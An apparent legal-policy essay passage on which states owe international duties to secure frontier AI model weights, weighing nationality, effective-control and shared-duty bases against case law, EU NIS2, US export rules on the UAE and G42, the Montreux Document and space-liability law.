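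Ownership is harder to establish. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Gulf funds are among its known investors, but EnterpriseAM found that the filing does not show how much they own, because none has reached the 5 percent disclosure threshold. The same problem would arise with a cloud provider whose shares trade daily. If the duty depended on ownership, outsiders might be unable to tell which state owed it, and the answer could change without the provider noticing.

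The November rule restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to customers headquartered in China. To address hidden ownership, it requires exporters to find out who owns or controls a data center's customers. If the data center will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of the forbidden use, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. States could use a similar presumption for providers that hold weights. This would help regulators, but an injured state would still not know which government to hold responsible.

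The data center's owner can also matter. In November 2026, the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar owned by American companies, and the rest are for the state-owned company QAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Two data centers in the same country with the same chips could therefore have different provider states.

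### Article 26 of the EU's NIS2 Directive

The European Union uses a test that better fits how cloud providers work. Its NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires companies in important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 26, the member state where a company is established usually supervises it, but cloud and data center providers, along with some other digital businesses, fall under the state of their "main establishment" in the Union.

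Under the directive, the member state where a cloud provider mainly takes its decisions on managing cybersecurity risk supervises it. If nobody can identify that state, or the provider takes those decisions outside the Union, supervision goes to the state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations. If that state cannot be identified either, supervision goes to the state where the provider has the most employees in the Union. A provider with no establishment in the Union must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services, and that state supervises it. According to the directive's preamble, the location of the machines does not determine which state supervises the provider.

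Suppose an American provider makes its European security decisions in Dublin and stores AI weights in a data center in Sweden. Under Article 26 of NIS2, Ireland is its main supervisor. Ireland can ask Sweden for help, and Sweden may then take measures against the provider within the limits of that request. Article 26 is good evidence that a group of governments can treat where a provider makes security decisions as more important than where it keeps its servers.

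Article 26 is weaker evidence for making the United States responsible for its cloud companies. If the provider makes its decisions in Seattle, Article 26 assigns supervision to the member state with the next-best link, not to the United States. The member states also have common security rules and a duty to assist each other, so Sweden can reasonably rely on Ireland. The UAE and the United States have no publicly known arrangement comparable to this.

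The test can also be hard to apply. A provider may have one team setting its password policy, another choosing which chips to buy and a third responding to attacks, each in a different country. Only the provider knows how these teams divide the work, and it could reorganise them to get a more lenient supervisor. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to NIS2, including simpler rules on jurisdiction. Article 26 stays the same unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the proposal.

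### The July 2026 rule on the UAE

The United States has used corporate nationality most openly in its dealings with the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, moved the country into a group of close export-control partners. But it kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, exempting only approved recipients, which are UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight companies headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

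The approval of the eight companies extends to their subsidiaries, so an Emirati subsidiary of Oracle benefits from its parent's nationality, which it could not do under *Barcelona Traction*. UAE government agencies are also approved, but that approval does not extend to companies the government owns. Anyone else in the UAE can ask the Commerce Department for approval and should get a decision within 30 days.

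The American companies can also use a licence exception for trusted partners to import other controlled goods, including thermal imaging cameras and other security equipment for their data centers. G42 and Core42 were approved only for computing items. The rule makes it easier for an American operator than for an Emirati one to equip a site against intruders, although G42 can still apply for a licence to buy the same cameras.

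#### What "U.S. companies" means

The preamble to the rule requires G42 and Core42 to apply for new approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it does not define the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control specialists said they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how G42 could meet it.

Under the binding part of the rule, which doesn't contain the phrase, the approval expires on 6 April unless the Bureau of Industry and Security gives notice otherwise. On a literal reading, G42 could register in Delaware in March and still lose its approval in April if the bureau did nothing. It also would not automatically join the eight American companies, because the rule lists them by name. The law firm Covington reads the two parts together and concludes that the approval will not expire if the companies become American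 first. The department probably intended this, but a company planning a multibillion-dollar data center would want written confirmation.

Observers have suggested that G42 could become American by incorporating in a US state, moving its headquarters or coming under an American parent. It could also split off its most sensitive operations and put them under American control, with their own board. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company. EnterpriseAM cites a September Bloomberg report that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In November, the company told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all requirements.

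G42 also has a commercial reason to resist becoming an American company. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep control of their data and systems, and if it were American, it would have to answer American warrants for that data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" this offer. An African government that had placed its own model with G42 might see the provider state change from the UAE to the United States without its consent.

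#### The lost licence conditions

When the United States approved up to 35,000 Nvidia chips for G42 in November 2025, it required "rigorous security and reporting" measures, Just Security reports. Only a first batch had reached G42 by the time of the July rule. Just Security objects that G42 can now buy far more chips, and host the most advanced models, without those conditions. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees, calling some of the commentary inaccurate and arguing that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

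The November rule addresses one of the critics' concerns, that without licence conditions Chinese companies could use chips in the UAE remotely. Its new control on data centers that serve Chinese customers applies worldwide. The control is in part 744 of the export regulations, and under the July rule, approval in the UAE does not override that part. G42 and the eight American companies should therefore be subject to the control.

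The November rule formally repealed the 2025 controls on model weights, as Holland & Knight explain. Those controls were unenforced, so the repeal removes little protection in practice. The concern about weights remains because American export rules now contain detailed checks on who may use a chip in Abu Dhabi but no published security standard for the weights stored beside it.

This weakens the argument that G42 would be safer if it were American. American nationality would give the United States more power over the company, but the United States would still have to write a rule on protecting weights. Its July rule includes no such requirement for Microsoft or Oracle, which are already American. If G42 stayed Emirati and its approval lapsed, it would need a licence or fresh approval for new chips, and the department could again demand security measures in return. The United States might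 then have more influence over G42's security than if the company became American and received chips freely, though that influence would fade once G42 had all the chips it wanted.

### A new nationality for the same servers

Suppose G42 reincorporates in the United States and nothing else changes. The weights stay on the same machines in Abu Dhabi, and the same technicians enter the building. The UAE owes the same duty as before on the territorial basis, but on the nationality basis the provider's share of the duty passes from the UAE to the United States, even though the risk of theft is the same.

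Whether it passes at all depends on how G42 becomes American and which test applies. The table applies each test to five possible changes, assuming nothing else about G42 changes.

| Change | Place of incorporation | Headquarters, or the ultimate parent's | Majority ownership | Place of security decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 re-registers in Delaware | United States | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| G42 moves its headquarters to the United States | UAE | United States | UAE | United States if the security managers move too |
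| An American company buys a majority | UAE | United States | United States | UAE until the buyer takes over those decisions |
| Many American investors together buy a majority | UAE | UAE | United States | UAE |
| G42 moves sensitive sites into a US subsidiary with its own American board | United States for those sites | United States if the subsidiary is run from there | UAE | United States if the board really decides |

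Re-registering in Delaware would make the provider American under the 1970 test, but the people who decide on passwords, updates and access would still work in Abu Dhabi, where American inspectors need Emirati consent. If the duty followed incorporation alone, a government could gain or lose responsibility for a data center through a filing that changed nothing inside it.

A purchase by an American cloud company could change which state owes the duty. The buyer might replace G42's administrative systems with its own and send security managers to the site, and the US government could regulate both. Assigning the duty to the state where security decisions are made gives the most sensible result here, because the duty would move with the work. For the same reason, selling shares to many small investors should not affect the duty.

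Responsibility is also harder to assign when a provider changes nationality between a security lapse and the resulting theft. Suppose G42 leaves an administrator's account poorly protected in March, reincorporates in the United States in April and loses a developer's weights through that account in May. The United States is the provider state on the day of the theft, but the UAE was the provider state when the weakness arose. The fairest solution is for each state to answer for what it failed to require while the company was incorporated there. The United States could reasonably say that a month was too short to find the flaw. The UAE could say that G42 was no longer its company in May, but it could still have ordered the repair as the host state.

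## The case for the state with effective control

On the effective-control view, the duty to secure AI weights belongs to whichever state can in practice prevent their loss, regardless of where the servers are or where the companies are registered. Registering G42 in Delaware, for example, would not change which state must secure the weights in Abu Dhabi.

The view rests on the old principle that "ought implies can", as Besson (2020) puts it in *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*. It would be unfair to blame state C for a theft through a remote administrator's account that nobody in C could see or close, or to blame state A for an unlocked door in C.

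International lawyers use "effective control" to mean a state's control of an actor, an area or an activity. The tests for these three kinds of control have different purposes, and a state can meet one while failing the others.

### Control of an actor

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's (2001) articles on state responsibility attributes people's conduct to a state when they act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. Any one of these links is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the law.

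In 1986, the International Court of Justice decided how much control a state must have over a group before the group's conduct counts as the state's own. The United States had financed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua argued that everything they did was therefore American conduct. The court held the United States responsible for its own support. It would have attributed the contras' abuses to the United States only if Washington had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Heavy subsidies and the contras' general dependence on American help did not prove such control.

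In 1999, the Appeals Chamber of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. The chamber held that it was enough for Yugoslavia to have "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. Yugoslavia had to do more than pay and arm them. It had to help plan and supervise their operations, but did not have to direct each one. The International Law Commission played down the conflict with *Nicaragua*, pointing out that the tribunal judged individuals, not states.

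The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, about the massacre of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia was by then the only respondent, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). The government in Belgrade had supported the Bosnian Serb army for years and paid some of its officers. But the court found no proof that the government had ordered the killings or controlled the operations that led to them, so it did not attribute them to Serbia. The court accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for classifying a war, but rejected it for attribution because the test stretched the link between a state and the conduct it answers for "almost to breaking point".

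When someone steals weights, these cases mostly concern state D. Suppose D's intelligence service pays a criminal group, supplies its hacking tools and mentions that foreign AI developers would make good targets. If the group then chooses the data center in C and plans the theft on its own, the theft is probably not D's act under the 2007 judgment. It would be D's act if D had instructed the group to take this developer's weights.

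C's government controls the firm that owns the building, but ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. The commentary to Article 8 gives the example of a state-owned Iranian oil company that had in effect seized property. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. If C's ministers told the firm to let an agent into the server room, C would be responsible for the theft. If the firm's guards failed to check a visitor's bag, C would be responsible only for its own failure to require better guards. Under Article 5, however, C would be responsible for the guards' conduct if its law had given the firm public powers, such as policing the site, and the guards were using them at the time.

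### Control of an area

Human rights treaties generally oblige a state to protect people within its jurisdiction. Courts presume that a state has jurisdiction in its own territory. Abroad, Besson explains, a state must have effective control over the person whose rights are at stake, which it may have by controlling the area where the person is. In 1996, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for keeping a Greek Cypriot woman from her land in northern Cyprus, because the Turkish army controlled that part of the island.

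The state that controls the area where a data center sits will nearly always be the host state. The exceptions would be data centers in a region under foreign occupation or inside a base that the host state had handed over to another country's forces. American troops at a base near Stargate UAE don't control the construction site. The "vault within a vault" that Microsoft once considered wouldn't give the United States control of an area either, since a company would decide who entered the vault.

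This test also works badly for the victims of a leak. If criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital in a fifth country, none of A, B and C controls the area where the patients are. C would have a duty towards patients in its own hospitals, but not towards patients in that country. Besson also describes a newer "procedural" kind of control, which a state can gain over someone abroad through court proceedings or an arrest warrant, but the patients have no such connection with any of the three states.

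### Control of an activity

Advisory Opinion 23, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued on 15 November 2017, extended states' duties to distant victims of environmental harm. Colombia had asked how far states' duties reach under the American Convention on Human Rights, according to Papantoniou (2018). The court accepted the two established grounds of jurisdiction abroad, control of territory and control of persons. DIPublico's *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* identifies a third ground in the opinion, effective control over the activities that caused the harm.

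Suppose a factory poisons a river that flows into the next country. *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, explains that the people downstream come under the jurisdiction of the factory's state if the pollution caused the damage to their rights. That state controls the activity and can prevent the harm, and it does not need to control the people or their land.

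This is much closer to what supporters of the effective-control basis want for weights, because the victims of a leaked model could be anywhere. But the Inter-American Court was considering activities inside the state's own territory, and a factory pollutes from one place. A model that runs in C may depend on administrators who work for a company in B and on a key server in A, so each state hosts or regulates part of the activity. The chain of causes is also longer than with pollution, because a stolen model does harm only after someone decides to misuse it.

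The opinion has limited authority over the states that matter most here. It is advisory, the United States has signed but not ratified the American Convention, and the Gulf states are outside the regional system. Other human rights bodies are divided on its test. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted a similar one in 2021, in a complaint by young people about greenhouse gas emissions. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way in a climate case brought by young Portuguese applicants against Portugal and 32 other states.

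Besson believes the Inter-American Court conflated two questions. In her view, whether someone has a human right against a state depends on the state's control over that person, while the state's control over the source of harm affects how much care it must take once it owes a duty. She argues that conflating the two turns a mere capacity to harm into a human rights duty, and she makes the same criticism of General Comment 24, one of the main supports for the home-state case. She still thinks states can and should owe duties of diligence in such situations, but on a different basis.

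Her criticism also limits the effective-control basis. Control can show which state is able to prevent a theft of weights, but the duty to do so must come from another rule, such as the Corfu Channel principle or a treaty.

### The capacity to influence

The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment contains a more flexible measure of a state's ability to prevent harm. Although the court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide under Article I of the Genocide Convention. This duty depended on Serbia's capacity to influence the killers and did not require control over them. The court assessed that capacity by considering Serbia's distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links with the main actors, and what international law allowed it to do.

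No other state had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders comparable to Serbia's. On 14 July 1995, while the massacre was under way, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, and pressed him to get aid agencies access to the people of Srebrenica. Milošević apparently agreed but claimed he had no control over the matter. Lack of control might have been a good answer to a claim that the massacre was attributable to Serbia, but Serbia still breached the duty to prevent, because Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk and had not used the influence it had.

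The court held that the duty to act begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but that the state is in breach only if the genocide then takes place. If a similar rule covered weights, A would have to act on a warning that thieves were targeting a data center, but no other state could claim a breach until they stole the weights.

A state also cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. The International Court of Justice applied this rule when deciding whether Serbia had breached its duty. On compensation, the court looked for a causal link and awarded no money because it could not find one. This is consistent with the seabed opinion, in which the chamber required a claimant to prove that the sponsor's failure led to the damage. An injured state might therefore win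 a ruling that A neglected the security of the weights and still receive nothing for the theft.

The judges expressly declined to set a rule for other duties of prevention, or to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent wrongs by others. States expressly promise in the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, but no equivalent promise is known for AI weights. Serbia was also subject to two orders the court made in 1993, one of which covered armed groups under Serbia's influence. The case therefore offers a way to measure a duty of prevention, but little guidance on whether states owe one for AI models.

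### Which test suits a duty of diligence

A duty of diligence would have almost no use if it applied only to states that met the attribution test. A state that effectively controls a theft has committed it, and, as the court reasoned about genocide, there is no point in asking whether that state also did enough to prevent the theft. The duty matters when someone else steals the weights and the state could have made that harder.

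The attribution test also concerns the wrong relationship. To attribute a theft to D, a court would examine how much control D had over the thieves during the operation. A, B and C have no such control, since they are trying to keep the thieves out, but they do have power over the people who look after the weights. Besson writes that, for diligence, any link is enough if it gives the state some control over the source of harm, and that this control "does not need to be 'effective'".

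Control is a matter of degree. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists control over the source of the harm among the factors that affect how much care is required, along with knowledge, capacity and the degree of risk. A state whose regulators can order a developer to withhold a key would owe a good deal of care, while one whose only link is a minority shareholder would owe little or none.

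A sceptic could object that influence over a careless custodian is not influence over the thief, who causes the harm. The International Court of Justice did measure Serbia's influence over the killers themselves. The objection is strong for an ordinary commercial model, which harms nobody by sitting in a data center. It is weaker for a model that could help with mass-casualty attacks, because a badly guarded copy is dangerous in itself. Regulators likewise treat a leaking chemical store as a source of danger even if a burglar broke the lock.

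Control of the activity is therefore the measure that fits weights best. It depends on a state's capacity to influence whoever can stop a copy from being made. "Effective control" is a misleading name for this measure. Denmark uses the phrase for due diligence, and Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual has a similar clause, but neither clearly covers machines that only a company runs.

### Who can stop a copy

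In the four-state example, an investigator would first find the person who could block each way of copying the weights, then identify the state that can lawfully make that person act. The table does this for four ways of keeping weights in C.

| Arrangement in C | Who can best stop a copy | State with most control | What that state cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases keys from A to machines with confidential computing | The developer, by withholding the key | A | A physical attack on the servers in C |
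| The provider's administrators can read the decrypted weights | The provider, by limiting who can log in | B | A leak by the developer's own staff |
| A partner based in C runs an air-gapped system with the keys on site | The partner and its guards | C | A flaw in hardware or software from abroad |
| Unencrypted weights are on drives in the building | Staff who can reach the drives | C | Remote copying through the provider's systems |

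The keys give A the most control before the model starts, because the developer can withhold a key to stop a machine from decrypting the weights the next time it loads them. A machine that has already loaded the weights may keep running, and a thief who has broken its protection may keep copying them. A would then need the provider to shut the machine down or C's police to disconnect it.

Administrators complicate the second arrangement because they may work outside B. When Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain American defence systems, China had police power over the engineers, but Microsoft could end their access from the United States. The power to remove access is more useful for preventing a theft, though the state where the engineer lives is better placed to question a suspect afterwards.

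D has little or no influence over any of these people. It may become the only state that can lawfully seize the stolen files once they arrive in D, but by then someone has already made the copy.

A state's duty extends only to what it can lawfully do. An intelligence agency in A may be able to break into the data center's network and erase the weights before thieves reach them, but that ability does not create a duty if the break-in would be unlawful. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the court recognised that a state may act only within the limits of international law, and the ruling against Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters shows that those limits apply even when a state has good reasons to act. Without this restriction, the governments with the most skilled hackers would owe duties to guard data centers all over the world.

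For Stargate UAE, the division of the duty depends partly on who will hold the encryption keys, which the companies have not disclosed. Because OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, the United States will probably have more influence than the UAE over who can log in, while the UAE will have more influence over physical access. The American share of the duty grows if the keys are kept in OpenAI's US offices, and the Emirati share grows if they are kept in a device that a local contractor maintains.

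### The company between the state and the key

Companies, not governments, hold all the keys and passwords in the table, so the state must work through them. A critic could say that A and B have control only because the developer is A's national and the provider is B's. The effective-control basis would then be the same as the nationality basis, with the same problems over subsidiaries and headquarters.

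Besson partly supports the critic. She finds it hard to say that a state effectively controls a company unless it directly controls the company's operations, including those of its foreign subsidiaries. In the cases she criticises, the only legal link was that the state had incorporated the company or authorised its exports. The United States has both links with its leading AI developers but doesn't direct their operations. Her argument is a good reason not to describe American power over OpenAI as effective control in the attribution sense. That power could still count in a test of diligence, where she accepts much weaker links.

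The critic is right about many real arrangements. If an American developer keeps its keys in California and rents machines from an American cloud company, the United States is both the home state and the provider state, and it probably has the most control too. In such cases the control test points to the same state as nationality does, and adds only a reason for choosing it.

The nationality and effective-control bases give different results when a company changes what it controls but not its nationality. Google, for example, can run Gemini in its own cloud region abroad or supply it to a foreign partner on an air-gapped machine. On the nationality basis, the United States owes the same duty in both cases because Google is American. On the effective-control basis, it owes much less for the air-gapped copy once Google has handed it over, because Google can no longer monitor the machine or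 log in to it.

They also differ when the people who hold the keys work outside the company's home country. Suppose the developer from A keeps its key server, and the staff who approve each release, at an office in state E. A can threaten the parent company with a fine, but E's courts can order the staff directly, and E's police can enforce the order. E would share the duty even though the developer is foreign and the weights have never been there. This looks more like a territorial rule than a nationality rule, but the relevant territory is where people control access to the weights.

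States have few kinds of power over a company beyond those that come from territory and nationality, so the effective-control basis is best understood as a way of weighing those two links and is less original than it first appears.

Governments also differ in how much power they have over their companies. A home state other than the United States might have no law that allows an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. That government could still ask its parliament for such a law, and it shouldn't escape the duty merely by leaving its regulators without powers. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles, conduct can be internationally wrongful even if the state's own law permits it. But passing a law takes time, so a government that learned of a threat last week can fairly say it had to rely on its existing powers.

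### Control that moves, hides or divides

An engineer can move a key server to another country in an afternoon, whereas a data center stays where it is and a change of corporate seat leaves a public record. If a developer moves its keys from state A to state B on Monday and has its weights stolen on Wednesday, state B had the most control at the time of the theft, but its government may not have known that the keys had arrived.

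The knowledge requirement protects B here. A's position is different if it had been warned about the developer's security and allowed the move without conditions. In human rights law, according to Besson, a state that loses control of part of its territory must still make diligent efforts to regain it. By analogy, A might have to order the developer to bring the keys back to a safer place. States could reduce the problem by requiring developers to report such moves in advance. Otherwise, the state with the most control will sometimes not know that it has it, and nobody else will be able to act.

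A test based on control also gives governments a reason to avoid having control. B could decline to regulate its provider's administrators and then say it had no influence over them. A developer could put its keys in a country with a weak regulator. If a court counted only the control a state used, the least careful government would have the lightest duty. The capacity to influence is a better measure because it includes what the state could have done but chose not to do.

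For an air-gapped copy, the court would have to consider A's capacity when the weights were exported. At that point, A could have refused the export or required hardware that the partner could not open. A could have foreseen that its decision would lead to losing control, so it should be responsible for that decision but not for each later lapse by the partner's guards.

However, almost any state could do something about almost any company if it tried hard enough. The 2025 American rule, for example, reached weights trained in France. To keep the duty reasonable, supporters have to require an existing, practical link to the people who can stop a copy, such as authority over the company that employs them or an office where they work. A past sale of chips would be too remote. Courts would still have to decide the cases in between, with no precedent on weights to guide them.

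Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Developers have good security reasons not to announce who holds their keys, but without that information an injured state cannot tell which government to complain to. As in *Corfu Channel*, a court could let the victim rely on inferences and expect A to explain what its developer's records show. That would help after a theft, when investigators can reconstruct who had access, but prevention depends on governments knowing beforehand which of them has to inspect the provider, approve the guards or set rules for the keys.

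Control may also be divided between states, and the effect on security depends on how. A developer can split a key so that the machines in C need one part from A and another from B. Either state can then stop the weights from being decrypted, and a thief has to defeat both companies to get the key. But if the thief can succeed either by bribing an administrator or by attaching a device to a server, B has to prevent the bribe and C has to prevent the tampering. Giving the duty only to the state with slightly more control would leave the other route open, and the ruling against Serbia suggests that neither state could excuse its own inaction by pointing to the other's.

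## The case for duties held by several states at once

Under international law, several states can owe duties at the same time. In the four-state example, A could owe a duty to regulate the developer, B a duty to regulate the provider and C a duty to police the building. Each would owe only what its own powers allow, which suits the way control over weights is divided.

Supporters of this view have to show that states can have overlapping duties of prevention under the law. They also have to explain why governments would carry out those duties instead of waiting for one another.

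### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) is the main general text on the subject, and the seabed chamber also drew on it. It covers lawful activities that could cause significant harm in another country. The "state of origin" must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. A state is the state of origin if the activity takes place in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control.

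Under this definition, A, B and C might all be states of origin. In its commentary on Article 1, the commission explains that a state's jurisdiction extends beyond its territory to other activities over which international law lets it exercise authority. B's regulation of how its cloud company administers machines abroad would arguably be an exercise of such authority. The commission uses "control" for states that run a place without a legal right to do so, as South Africa did in Namibia, so the term does not cover a company's control of a server.

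When several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, the commission expects them to comply "individually and, when appropriate, jointly", which is good support for shared duties. However, the same commentary calls territorial jurisdiction "the dominant criterion" and gives it priority when jurisdictions compete. In 1986, after the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, Switzerland accepted the territorial state's role by acknowledging that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately. On a strict reading of the commentary, only C would owe the duty.

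The two passages are consistent if jurisdictions "compete" only when states make incompatible demands. State A can require the developer to keep its encryption keys at home while State C, where the data center is located, requires the data center's owner to search visitors' bags. These orders don't conflict. If State A wanted to send its own inspectors into the data center, State C's jurisdiction would prevail.

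A June 2001 draft of the commentary supports this reading. In it, the International Law Commission introduced the sentence on concurrent jurisdiction with a passage about places where several states may exercise powers "that are not incompatible". Its examples were waters off a coast, where coastal states and ships' flag states have different powers. The final text omits the passage. The draft suggests that the commission accepted overlapping duties in principle but was thinking about ships, so it had not considered whether a cloud company's home state owes a duty for a data center abroad.

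#### The limit to physical consequences

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission added this limit to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. In its example, the articles cover the danger that a stockpile of weapons will explode, which comes from the materials themselves, but the stockpile does not in itself entail that anyone will use the weapons in a war.

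Stolen weights are much more like weapons that someone later uses than like an explosion in the weapons store, because a copy harms nobody until someone decides to misuse it. The June draft expressly excluded consequences of "an intervening policy decision", but the final version dropped those words. A supporter of a broad reading could argue that the articles can now cover harm through a thief's crime. But the commission kept the stockpile example and still requires the harm to arise from the nature of the activity, so the articles probably do not cover the theft of weights. Costa Rica's published position, which accepts harm without physical effects, is more useful here.

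Other parts of the articles would suit dangerous models well. They cover risks of disastrous harm even when the probability is low, and they require states to keep looking for new risks. The commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model already running in C can help someone make a biological weapon. A and C would then have to reconsider the model's security, although nothing in the data center had changed.

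The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the topic, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. The commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles bind states only where they reflect customary law, and the commission's evidence that they do comes mostly from environmental cases.

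### The Montreux Document

Governments have already divided duties by role for private military and security companies. These companies expanded quickly in the early 2000s, and some people believed that no international law applied to them. A company could be registered in one country, work for a second and carry weapons in a third. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together 17 governments, including those of Afghanistan, Iraq, China and the United States, to clarify the law.

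States agreed in September 2008 on the text reproduced in the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009). The document is not legally binding. By September 2023, 59 states were taking part, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*.

The document defines three roles. A contracting state hires the company directly, and keeps that role if the company subcontracts the work. A territorial state is one where the company operates. The home state is where the company is registered or incorporated, or where it has its principal place of management if that is a different state.

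This management rule would prevent some of the problems with corporate nationality. If G42 re-registered in Delaware but its managers stayed in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would remain its home state. A Microsoft subsidiary incorporated in Abu Dhabi could count as American if its principal management were in the United States, whereas under *Barcelona Traction* it would be Emirati. There would still be disputes over where a company's principal management is, and the people who decide on passwords and access may be in a different country from general management. The rule also gives each company only one home state, while the seabed rules can require two sponsors.

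#### Existing law and good practice

Part One of the document restates existing duties. All three states must, "within their power", ensure that the companies respect international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. They must take appropriate measures to prevent and suppress violations. They also have duties under human rights law and must investigate certain international crimes. The wording for territorial and home states is almost identical, but they have different powers to carry out these duties. A territorial state can send police to the site, while a home state can regulate the company's management.

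Contracting states have additional duties because they chose to use the company. They may not hire it for tasks that humanitarian law reserves for the state, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. They are also responsible for its violations when these are attributable to them under the rules of attribution. Even states with no connection to the company must do what they can to ensure respect for humanitarian law.

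Part Two recommends good practices, but no state is legally obliged to follow any particular one. It advises contracting states to check a company's record and ownership before hiring it, apply equivalent standards to subcontractors, and be able to remove individual employees. Territorial states should license companies through a central authority with enough trained staff, and home states should have an authorisation system. States considering a similar text for AI weights could also separate law from advice, so that governments can agree on useful measures without first agreeing that the law requires them.

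#### Applying the roles to weights

The three roles do not correspond neatly to the host, home and provider states.

| Montreux role | Closest equivalent for weights | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial state | Host state C | The document addresses abuses by the company, whereas the company holding the weights is usually the thieves' victim |
| Home state | Provider state B for the provider, home state A for the developer | Two companies may have custody, so two states can have this role |
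| Contracting state | Usually none, because the developer is a private customer | B's company sells the cloud service, and B's government has not hired anyone |

A government has the contracting role only when it is the customer. If a ministry in C obtains an air-gapped model and hires a contractor to run it, C is both the territorial and the contracting state, and it can write security requirements into the contract. When OpenAI rents machines from Microsoft, no government has the contracting role. The United States may have approved the arrangement, but that would not make it a party to the contract.

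The larger difficulty is where the duties come from. Part One of the Montreux Document relies on existing law, such as the Geneva Conventions and human rights treaties. The ICRC's *Speaking law to business* (2018) notes that the source and extent of a state's obligations may vary with its role. No known treaty contains equivalent obligations for AI weights. A Montreux-style document on AI would therefore have a short, disputed Part One on legal obligations and a long Part Two on good practices.

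### Joint liability for space objects

Shared responsibility goes further in space law. Under the 1972 *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, states that jointly launch an object are "jointly and severally liable" for any damage it causes, so a victim state can claim all its compensation from any one of them. The launching states may agree on how to divide the cost, but their agreement does not limit the victim's claim. A state that provides the territory or facility for a launch counts as a participant, even if the object belongs to another country.

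Under a similar rule for weights, the victims of a leak could make a claim without first finding out whether the thief used an administrator's password or an unlocked door. They could obtain full compensation from A, B or C, and those states would then settle their shares among themselves. When two space objects collide and damage a third state, the convention requires the two launching states to share the cost according to their fault, or equally if the extent of each state's fault cannot be established.

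However, launching states accepted this liability by treaty, and no state has made a similar commitment about weights. Participants in a launch also share a single operation, while A, B and C may never have discussed the data center. The International Law Commission treats the convention as a special regime that can impose liability even when a launch was lawful, whereas a state that took enough care to meet a duty of due diligence would owe nothing.

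Joint liability could also discourage countries from hosting data centers. A host state might have to pay for a worldwide disaster that began with a mistake at the provider's headquarters, and then try to recover the money from the provider's home state. A rich country could take that risk more easily than a poor one. This risk would give the host state a strong reason to ask about the provider's security before approving the site, but it might instead refuse to host the most capable models.

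### Article 47 and separate failures

Without a special treaty, the general rules of state responsibility apply. Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its prevention articles, covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state may claim against any of them but may not recover more than its total loss. A state that pays may have a right to recover part of the payment from the others. The commission explains that Article 47 neither creates a general rule of joint and several liability nor rules out such liability in a particular case.

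A case brought by Nauru left open how much one state owes when several share responsibility. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered the island together, but Nauru sued only Australia for compensation for mined-out phosphate land. The International Court of Justice allowed the case to proceed without the other two states, but did not decide whether Australia would owe all or only part of the damages. Australia then settled for an amount corresponding to Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

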